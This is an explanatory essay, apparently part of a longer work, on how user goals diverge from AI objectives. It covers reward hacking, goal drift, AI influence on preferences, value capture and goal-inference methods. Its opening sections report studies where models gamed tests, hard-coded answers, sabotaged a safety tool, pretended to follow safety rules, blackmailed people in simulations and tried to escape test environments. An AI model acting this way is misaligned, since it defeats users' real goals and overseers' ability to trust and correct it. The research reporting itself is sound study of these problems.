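In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on whether learning to hack changes a model in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. They had not trained it to do any of these things. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in conversation, but not in programming.

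They then tried telling the model during training that hacking was allowed. It still hacked, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared. Strict warnings against hacking made that other behaviour worse. One explanation is that a model learns to break rules when it cheats despite a warning, but not when it has been told that cheating is allowed.

Other researchers have reproduced part of this result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The versions that learned to hack became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. With permission to hack, the model scored about as well in these scenarios as versions that had never learned to hack. But Jose and Stastny note that another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving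 permission.

A follow-up by Anthropic in August 2026 suggests that the damage can be narrower. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on 80 of its real training environments that allowed or encouraged hacking, according to the Japanese trade site ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward function. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that the model behaved no worse than the ordinary one on requests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with terrorism unless the researchers told it that its work would be graded and made the grader easy to see. The two Anthropic studies started from different models, so they don't settle how far the effects of hacking usually spread. Anthropic also reviewed the training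 environments it was using and found hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in over 10% of them.

### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

The agent in the boat race couldn't have stated its designers' goal, but a language model often can. When a model states the goal and still pursues the score, people have inferred that it understands the goal but isn't motivated to pursue it. Here, a system is motivated by a goal if it changes its behaviour when it learns that something else would serve the goal better, which needn't involve feelings.

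There is good evidence that models often have the relevant facts. After each task, Ghosh asked the model to report what it had changed and anything the user should know. In all 55 cheats, the model disclosed what it had done. In one report, it said the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Sonnet and Opus had disclosed none of their 52 cheats in the text they wrote before Ghosh asked. The evidence from other tasks is more mixed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 attempts in which models had hacked. In 59.3%, the model had identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In the rest, it had done neither, so a misunderstanding remains possible.

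*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that hacks are deliberate because models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and because models that hack once almost always hack again. The acknowledgement is relevant to whether a hack is deliberate. The repetition rules out chance but not misunderstanding, since a child who has misunderstood the rules of a game will also break them repeatedly.

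A better test is to tell the model more clearly what the user wants. Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation if the model then stops cheating than if it continues. METR's results from 2025 point to motivation, because asking the model not to cheat made little difference. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from over 85% to 1% under clearer instructions, which suggests that much of its cheating came from how it interpreted loose ones. Ghosh's results suggest that both matter. On 60 impossible problems, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times with the ordinary instructions and once when told not to special-case the tests. But adding "This session is recorded", which gives no information about what the code should do, also reduced the number to 6. Ignorance of the user's wishes doesn't easily explain that fall, although the sentence may have hinted that the user cared how the model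 passed.

One reason not to take a model's statements at face value is that a question can prompt knowledge that played no part in the behaviour. In a study by Bond and colleagues, students recognised about half of their own objectives only when they saw them on a list, but this doesn't mean they lacked the motivation to pursue them. Similarly, a model may correctly identify the user's intention when asked, without having used this knowledge while writing code.

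A model's reasoning can also adapt to a conclusion that training has rewarded. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small open model five rules, including never to game an evaluation and to avoid harm, then rewarded it for breaking them. In one experiment, it learned to hack coding tests despite the rules. In another, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The same model without the rules argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. A model like this can state a rule correctly and still misjudge whether it applies, so its failure doesn't fit neatly under either poor understanding or poor motivation. Other models have judged the case correctly and gone ahead anyway.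 According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had noted in their reasoning that their attack was out of scope.

A model's stated view of reward hacking may not predict how learning to hack affects it. Jose and Stastny trained their model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. If it had absorbed the view as deeply as it appeared to, learning to hack should have done little further harm. Instead, it ended up more misaligned than a model that had learned to hack without the documents. The Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) quotes Anthropic as cautioning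 that a model's explanations alone can't reliably establish its motives.

These objections apply less strongly to reasoning that a model needs to carry out the hack. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received clues. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. Written plans for a complicated hack are therefore fairly good evidence of how the model did it, but weaker evidence of why. A model may not need a written plan for a simple special case.

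Gui instead thinks that searching for the published fix is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked the answer, not a sign of intelligence. This would make the models more like the programs that played dead than like a dishonest student, and would explain why they kept searching an environment that contained no answers. But Gui examined the models' behaviour, not their training, so his explanation is a conjecture. A fixed habit would also not easily explain why a single sentence had such a large effect in Ghosh's experiments, unless the models had learned to cheat only without such a warning.

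The most direct evidence on motivation comes from an OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment, described by Rogero, that doesn't rely on asking the model. Højmark and colleagues trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, then observed what each version did when the user's instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its original training progressed. This suggests that training can make a model's behaviour depend on the score even when it has information about what the user wants. However, the experiment tested only one model, and it assumes that the added beliefs work like ordinary ones, which Jose and Stastny's results give some reason to doubt.

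The explanation affects what Mary should do about the line at the end of her introduction. If the program misunderstood her, she can tell it that she wants readers to learn how Hush works. If its training has made it pursue the score, telling it this may not be enough, and she should test the next draft with questions the program has never seen.

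## When the user's goal changes

Mary's goals have mostly stayed the same while a program worked on them. But people often change their minds before the work is finished, and the program may keep pursuing the old request. The program may also change what she wants, for example by steering her towards something easier to supply. Or she may watch a score for so long that she starts to want a high score for its own sake. These cases are worth distinguishing because updating the objective to match her latest goal solves the first problem but can reward or hide the other two.

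### Objectives that go out of date

A user can drop a goal as soon as her beliefs change, but a system keeps its old objective until something replaces it. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models handle such changes. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, represents a request as a set of requirements, which a simulated user can add to, delete or replace.

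Suppose Mary asks an agent for a summary of Hush and then changes her request three times:

| Mary's message | Requirements that now apply |
|---|---|
| First request | For nurses; mentions the hospital trial |
| Adds a word limit | For nurses; mentions the hospital trial; under 100 words |
| Deletes the trial | For nurses; under 100 words |
| Replaces nurses with engineers | For engineers; under 100 words |

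An agent that still mentions the trial is pursuing an outdated objective. The old request can also affect the summary in less visible ways. For example, the agent may have decided early on to leave out the algorithm because nurses wouldn't need it. If it sticks to that decision after Mary changes the audience to engineers, the summary is still partly written for nurses, even though it doesn't mention them.

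To build the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues took existing tasks in areas such as programming, mathematics and database queries, and invented conversations in which the user's final goal is the original task, so the original grading method still works. The user replaces some details she gave earlier and withdraws some constraints. The researchers included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. After the last change, the user asks for the answer without repeating what she wants.

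Eight models received 125 tasks, first as a single message and then as conversations with increasing amounts of outdated information. The table shows how often each model's answers were fully correct.

| Model | Single message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 26.4% |
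| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 went from 74 fully correct answers to 23. The models did better on single messages than the percentages show, because 42 of the tasks ask for summaries or descriptions, which count as correct only if they get a perfect score. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got a perfect score on those tasks, so it could reach at most 66%.

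The harder conversations were also longer, and models might do worse in long conversations. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, then filled the rest of the conversation with confirmations that nothing had changed. The model's average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734 in these conversations, 0.778 when it got the request as a single message, and 0.469 in conversations of the same length in which the request changed. Length therefore explains little of the loss overall, though it explains all of it on the 21 mathematics problems, where the model scored 0.667 in both kinds of conversation and 0.952 on single messages.

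This control doesn't show that outdated information caused the rest of the loss, because it gives the model every requirement at the start, whereas in the changing conversations the model also has to assemble the request from pieces. A closer comparison would give the model the requirements one at a time without changing any. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often correctly left out a deleted requirement. When a value changed in tasks that required calling a software function, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place, which means the model had picked up the change but applied it incorrectly.

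A natural repair is to keep the objective up to date. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, in which a second model, the tracker, maintains a list of the requirements that still apply. When the user drops a requirement, the tracker also removes any conclusions that depended on it. They tested this with Qwen3.5-122B on the medium conversations. (Scores are comparable only within an experiment, since this model's score without help was lower here than in the test of length.)

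| Help given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.367 |
| A running summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| Another method of compressing the conversation | 0.392 |
| StateForge | 0.467 |
| The correct final list of requirements | 0.549 |
| The final request as a single message | 0.778 |

Summaries may help so little because they can preserve both the old value and the new one. StateForge recovers about a quarter of the loss. But even a perfect list recovers less than half of it while the old conversation remains in the context, so keeping the objective correct isn't enough. It is also unclear whether the tracker needs to be so elaborate. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap with the same computing budget scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

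Mary may find it easier to restate her whole final request at the end. In a separate test, agents used tools to handle tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. Changes to the request lowered their average score from 0.697 to 0.594, but the score was 0.720 when the user restated the whole final request at the end. The share of fully correct results was 19% in all three conditions, so restating the request improved only partial credit. Mary could also copy her final request into a new conversation, which would turn her task into the single-message version.

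Restating the request only works if the user knows that her goal has changed and says so. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) tested agents with simulated users who don't announce such changes. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, covers online shopping and customer service for a shop and an airline. The user's first request is already faulty; for example, it may leave out a requirement. Her patience falls each time the agent asks a question, and falls further when she rejects a proposal. Her goal may change as her patience runs low, or because of the agent's question. For example, when asked which colour she wants, she may realise that she would prefer a different one.

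In the shop's customer service tasks, an agent that never asked questions succeeded 33% of the time after the user's goal changed. One that asked questions, kept a record of the user's requirements and checked its work succeeded 62% of the time. In the online shopping tasks, the figures were 46% and 53%. Outdated goals were a minor cause of failure there. Agents failed about half of the time after a change, but by the benchmark's measure, they failed by delivering what the user used to want only 4% to 10% of the time.

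The benchmark can't show whether asking questions makes people change their minds more often, because the researchers fixed the number of chances for a change in advance. They did this so that agents that ask more don't face more changes. They also checked their assumptions against 16,596 sessions on a commercial agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch between what the user asked for and what she wanted. That figure includes poorly worded requests, so it isn't an estimate of how often people change their goals.

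### When the system changes the goal

Both benchmarks count an agent as correct when it follows the user's latest goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this standard is doubtful. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant must either go against her earlier request or overrule her current one.

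The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence what Alice wants. For an assistant that has learned to maximise her later satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She would end up eating badly but satisfied with the help she got.

Most mathematical models of reinforcement learning leave no room for this, because they score everything with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on which version of the person judges it, and the designer has to choose a version. If *R*(θ, *t*) is the value of what happens at step *t* to a person in state θ, three of the options are:

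initial goal: sum of *R*(θ at the start, *t*) over all steps

current goal: sum of *R*(θ at step *t*, *t*) over all steps

final goal: sum of *R*(θ at the end, *t*) over all steps

Suppose Mary wants to learn to write clearly and uses an assistant for two weeks. Each week it can either coach her or write her text for her. At first, a week of coaching is worth 6 to her and a week of having her text written is worth 1. But if the assistant writes for her, by the end of that week she no longer cares about learning and only wants finished text. From then on, a week of having her text written is worth 10 to her and a week of coaching is worth 2.

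| Assistant's plan | By her initial goal | By her current goal each week | By her final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach her both weeks | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Write for her both weeks | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Coach her, then write for her | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Write for her, then coach her | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

If the company surveys Mary at the end and trains the assistant to do well on her answers, the assistant will score highest by writing for her from the start. She will sincerely say the assistant was very useful, and the company will see a score of 20 instead of 12. The assistant could learn to do this without understanding that it was changing her.

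The comparison also assumes that a 10 from the changed Mary means as much as a 10 from the original one. If her new goal only makes her rate more generously, and her ratings should count for half, the second plan is worth 10 by her final goal and coaching is the better plan. We can't tell from the ratings alone which scale is right.

Judging a system by the user's final goal is attractive because people often understand their wants better in hindsight. But this standard ignores what the user wanted earlier, so it places no limit on how the system may change her. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that the standard way of training language models on human preferences resembles this option, because people judge an answer after they have read it. They think this may help explain sycophancy.

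Judging each moment by the goal the person has at that moment seems fairer, and in Mary's case coaching then scores 12 and writing for her 11. But over three weeks coaching scores 18 and writing for her 21, so a longer plan favours changing her. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The first showing loses 100 points because he hates it, and each later one gains 100 because he now likes it, so the total is positive from the third showing. They also prove a general result for cases where the person has two possible reward functions, a change is permanent, and each action has only one possible result. If the person's average reward per step would be higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. They think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come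 closest to judging by the goal of the moment, because each click reflects what the user wants when they click.

A designer might respond by making the system plan less far ahead. This removes the incentive to change Bob, but it can create others. A system that considers only the next click will always choose clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait makes the user trust it less.

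Judging by the initial goal would protect both Mary and Bob. But people can have good reasons to change their minds, and a system that serves only the initial goal may obstruct them. If someone begins therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought that he approves of, a chatbot that serves his initial goal will encourage those patterns. This option also leaves the system with an incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. To serve his initial goal, a system would push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he was.

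Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the judge and find a serious flaw in each. One of their own proposals is to accept a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. Suppose that writing on her own is worth 3 a week to Mary whichever goal she has, so doing nothing for two weeks is worth 6. Two weeks of coaching would fail the test because they are worth only 4 to the changed Mary, and having everything written for her would fail because it is worth only 2 to the original Mary. A week of each would pass because it is worth 7 to one Mary and 12 to the other. In Bob's case, though, only doing nothing passes, and a system would be useless if the rule often forbade it to act.

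No formula is likely to do much better, because the same numbers can describe harmful and helpful influence. A good teacher may also make students want things they didn't want before, even if they enjoy themselves less at first. People judge these cases by how the students' wants changed and what they want now, and the reward includes neither. Of the three options, the final goal is still the worst choice for a system with much influence over its users, because it counts any successful influence in the system's favour.

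There is little direct evidence of how often AI systems change people's goals. The chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned to exploit gullible ones, but those users weren't designed to have lasting goals that could change. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists shifts in users' goals among the possible effects of prolonged chatbot use, and argues that researchers could miss such effects by testing one conversation at a time. The controlled studies it describes mostly last three to twelve weeks and measure things like loneliness and dependence, so they don't show whether people's goals changed.

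### When people adopt the measure

A person can also change her own goal to fit the objective, even when no system is optimising for that change. Accounting researchers call a closely related mistake surrogation. For example, a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may start to treat customer survey scores as though they were customer satisfaction.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this phenomenon "surrogation" and tested what encourages it. People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one, so they expected people to judge whether a number had gone up instead of whether a strategy was working. In two experiments, they compared managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy with managers whose pay depended on several. As predicted, surrogation was more common with a single measure. Several measures of the same strategy can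 give conflicting results, which may remind people that none of them is the strategy itself.

Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the managers still tended to treat the measure as the strategy when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when raising the measure cost them money. In a later study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less if they had helped select the strategy, but that taking part in discussions about it did not have the same effect. This is presumably because people who choose a strategy remember its purpose.

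The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change in *Value Capture* (2024). A relative of his planned a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached their daily Fitbit targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

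Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, has three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They encounter an explicit version of some value in their surroundings, usually a simpler one and often a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life. In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he describes the last condition as "the simplified version takes over".

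A person can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel better in her body can aim for a daily step count, then check after a few months whether she does feel better. If not, she tries something else. The step count is a proxy, and she decides whether to keep using it. Mary would be using the Flesch-Kincaid grade in this way if she shortened her sentences to lower it and then checked whether newcomers understood her better.

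Nguyen's best evidence comes from a study of the *US News & World Report* rankings of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, students had to ask what they wanted from a legal education, because schools had different missions. Afterwards, most students in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder examined seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some of this must be ordinary prudence, since employers look at the rankings too. Nguyen thinks most of the students cared about the rankings directly, but this is hard to tell from online posts. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer example. Governments became very keen to improve their rank, although no reward depended on it.

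Surrogation and value capture overlap, but the difference matters for correcting the mistake. The manager who surrogates still wants satisfied customers, so he should change course if he sees that customers with high survey scores are leaving. If he has been captured completely, he wants the score itself, and this news gives him no reason to change. Nguyen also describes an intermediate case, which he calls application capture. An academic may sincerely say that she values truth and understanding, yet judge each of her papers by its citations, so asking about her goal would not reveal the problem.

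### Whether the gap has closed

Suppose Mary started using the Flesch-Kincaid grade to help newcomers, but now wants the lowest grade she can get. Her program minimises the grade. It is not obvious whether her goal still differs from the program's objective.

One answer is that the gap has closed. Mary is now trying to get a low grade, so that is her goal. Her old goal has no special authority just because she had it first. People take most of their values from family, friends and teachers to begin with. Their goals can also change later, as when someone who takes up running to lose weight comes to care about her time over ten kilometres. Many people also choose to be captured. As Nguyen acknowledges, they buy a Fitbit because they know the step count will get them to walk more. If Mary is happy with her grade, a designer who insists that she really wants something else is replacing her judgement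 with his own.

The other answer is that the gap is still there, though perhaps less obvious, because Mary may not have changed her goal at all. She could learn that readers understand Draft B far better, although Draft A has the lower grade. If she then goes back to Draft B, she wanted readers to understand her all along and had mistaken the program's objective for her goal.

Nguyen would still object if the news left Mary unmoved. He thinks that working out one's values, and adjusting them with experience, is a central part of governing oneself. A person who adopts a ready-made measure leaves this work to its designer, who had to choose something an institution could easily record for everyone. The grade formula does not reflect Mary's readers, subject or tastes.

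This objection doesn't apply equally to every measure. A vague value isn't always better than a precise one. A person whose rich idea of fitness never led her to exercise may be better off with a crude step count, even by her own original standards. Nguyen accepts that capture may sometimes be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, but his objection explains why Mary's consent isn't enough.

The objective now matches what Mary wants, as the first answer says, but the program hasn't necessarily served her well. She never achieved her earlier goal, and newcomers still can't follow her paper. Judging only by the final goal would reward a system for changing what its users want instead of helping them. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the results serve her current goal and whether they served her original one.

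When a user's earlier and new goals conflict, it matters how her goal changed. The new goal deserves more weight if she knew what she was giving up and still preferred it. This test is imperfect because someone captured by a score may use that same score to judge whether it was worth adopting. It would help to have her write down what she hopes the score will do for her before she has spent months using it.

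### Goals that AI writes for people

If people adopted any clear goal a system gave them, AI tools could easily close the gap between a user's goal and the system's objective, for better or worse. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested whether people take on goals that a language model writes for them. They recruited 470 American adults early in the year, leaving out anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions. All participants wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to type them out word for word so that both groups did some typing.

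Another language model scored the AI-written goals much higher on how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound they were. Human raters, who scored 90 of the goals, also found the AI-written ones much better. But the participants themselves responded less favourably to the AI-written goals.

| | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
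| Feeling that the goals are theirs (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who returned for the second survey and relies on what they said they had done. One concrete step counted as acting on a goal, so the figures don't show how many people achieved their goals. The effect on people's sense of ownership was largest for those with little general confidence in their abilities. Chi and colleagues think these people are the most likely to ask an AI for help.

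Chi and colleagues conclude that people neglected the AI-written goals because they didn't feel the goals were theirs. In their analysis, this feeling accounts for about a third of the difference in action between the two groups. But the groups also had different goals. The model had to use an account of each person's past year to guess what they wanted, and nobody could reject or edit its guesses. Participants gave the AI-written goals lower ratings for reflecting what they truly wanted, so a simpler explanation is that the model often guessed wrong. An experiment could separate the explanations by having a model reword goals that people had already chosen.

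*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a related trial in which 543 people developed personal goals step by step with one of five chatbots. Guidance and feedback improved their goals and plans but did not make them more committed or more inclined to act. Improving the wording of a goal therefore seems to do little for motivation, even when people help to form the goal themselves.

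Chi and colleagues' participants also didn't come to feel more ownership of the goals they had received. Their sense of ownership averaged 4.23 after two weeks, almost the same as at the start. The contrast with the stories about step counts and rankings may be due to feedback. A Fitbit shows its wearer a number that she can raise at any moment, whereas these participants typed out their goals once and then heard nothing for two weeks. A tool that also scored people every day on the goals it had written might well get more of them to act, but it might also leave them caring about the score. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

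## Inferring the goal during use

A system that treats its objective as final will not look for signs that the objective is wrong. An alternative is to treat the user's instructions, her behaviour and even an objective she has written down as evidence of her goal, and to revise the estimate as more evidence arrives. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule:

probability of a goal after the evidence ∝ (probability of the goal before) × (probability of the evidence if she has that goal)

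The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a program assigns equal probabilities to Mary wanting a clearer section and wanting a better-presented evaluation. She opens her table of results, which she would do 60% of the time if she cared about the evaluation and 20% if she cared about clarity. The probability that she wants help with the evaluation rises from 50% to 75%. If she then rewrites a confusing sentence, which is three times as likely if she wants clarity, that probability falls back to 50%.

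The hard part is the last factor in the formula, which requires a model of how people with a given goal behave.

### A written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to reward functions. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward that works well there. The robot later meets lava. Alice hadn't anticipated this, so her reward doesn't penalise lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

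They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she truly values in the environment she has in mind. Let *w* be the reward she writes, *t* her true reward, and *M* that environment:

P(*w* | *t*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of what the robot does in *M* when it follows *w*)

Here exp(*x*) means e^*x*, and β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. If β is zero, she writes rewards at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true reward:

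P(*t* | *w*, *M*) ∝ P(*w* | *t*, *M*) × P(*t*)

Suppose Alice is equally likely to dislike grass or not to mind it, and she can write a reward that penalises grass or one that ignores it. In her garden, the penalty makes the robot take a detour. The detour is worth 2 points to her if she dislikes grass and −1 point, because of the lost time, if she doesn't mind it. With β at 1, she would write the penalty with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 if she dislikes grass, and e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1) = 0.27 if she doesn't mind it. A robot that finds the penalty in its reward should therefore be 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 77% confident that she dislikes grass.

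The same calculation gives no information about lava. The garden has none, so the robot behaves identically there whether its reward penalises lava, ignores it or favours it. Alice is equally likely to write any of these three rewards, whatever she would think of lava, so the one she wrote doesn't change the probabilities assigned to her possible views on it.

Knowing this is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the long route takes eight steps, all on dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for lava.

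| True value of stepping on lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 16 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −4 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average over many possible rewards still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single average reward, which ignores the uncertainty. They therefore have the robot choose the route whose worst case is best, which is the long one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other cautious rules, such as comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

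In simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava, this cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also avoided a form of reward hacking. In that test, its two sensors always agreed during training, but it later met lava that looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other. The robot went to a real target, on which both sensors agreed. Both robots did worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and based the reward on the labels. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because the reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of what its sensors measured. These were all small simulations, and no human designer took part.

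The main drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar square held gold worth 10 points, it would still take the long route and lose 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that such a robot would need to ask its designer questions.

### Learning from behaviour

Most users never write a reward. *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2018) estimates one from logs of what users did. The method assumes that the probability that a user takes a path through the system rises exponentially with the reward it gives her, and finds the reward that makes the logged paths most probable. It then changes the system so that users can earn more of this reward, lets them adapt, and repeats the process. In simulations with 64 states and four possible actions, this increased users' expected reward. But unlike the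 simulated users, real users may not behave optimally or have a reward of exactly the form that the method assumes.

This approach also assumes the user doesn't know that a system is learning from her. If she does know, she can act in ways that make her goal easier to infer.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an assistant who share a goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is another name for it. The game has a set of situations, *s*, a set of actions for each player, and a set of possible goals, θ. At the start, chance picks a goal and shows it only to the person. At each step *t*, both players act and both receive the same reward, *R*, which depends on the goal. They try to maximise:

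average of the sum over all steps of γ^(*t* − 1) × *R*(*s*, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

As before, γ discounts later rewards. The assistant starts with the probability of each goal and observes what the person does, so it can update its estimate of θ during the game.

The person's approval doesn't appear in the formula, so the assistant gains nothing by merely seeming helpful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the shared reward gives the person an incentive to teach and the assistant an incentive to learn, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

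The assistant also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it is 60% sure that Mary wants clarity. The right kind of help is worth 10 to her, the wrong kind is worth −5, and having to answer a question is worth −2. If it guesses, she can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If it asks first, she gets 10 − 2 = 8. Once it is more than about 87% sure, it should help without asking.

Teaching the assistant can be worth some extra effort. Mary might rewrite one sentence slowly to show the assistant what she means by "clear". However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) objects that the best teacher has to think about how the machine learns as well as the task, so it may be easier just to do the task well. In small games, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found solutions in which the person does teach and the assistant interprets her actions as teaching (*An Efficient, Generalized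 Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Their method also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person and the assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

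An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting from acting. Their network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. When they tested both methods with the same simulated person, the new assistant built 27% of the house and the best version of the standard one built 7%.

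They also compared it with an assistant that they had trained to imitate a human expert, this time using a more realistic simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house five times, first for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero had built the walls too high and the participant broke a block or two, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

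This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what someone does. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than current ways of training chatbots, because the researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with a full version of training on human preferences. They thought people would find single moves, such as a step to the left, too hard to judge. The participants also had a complete plan in front of them that never changed, whereas Mary may not know what a clear introduction looks like until she sees one.

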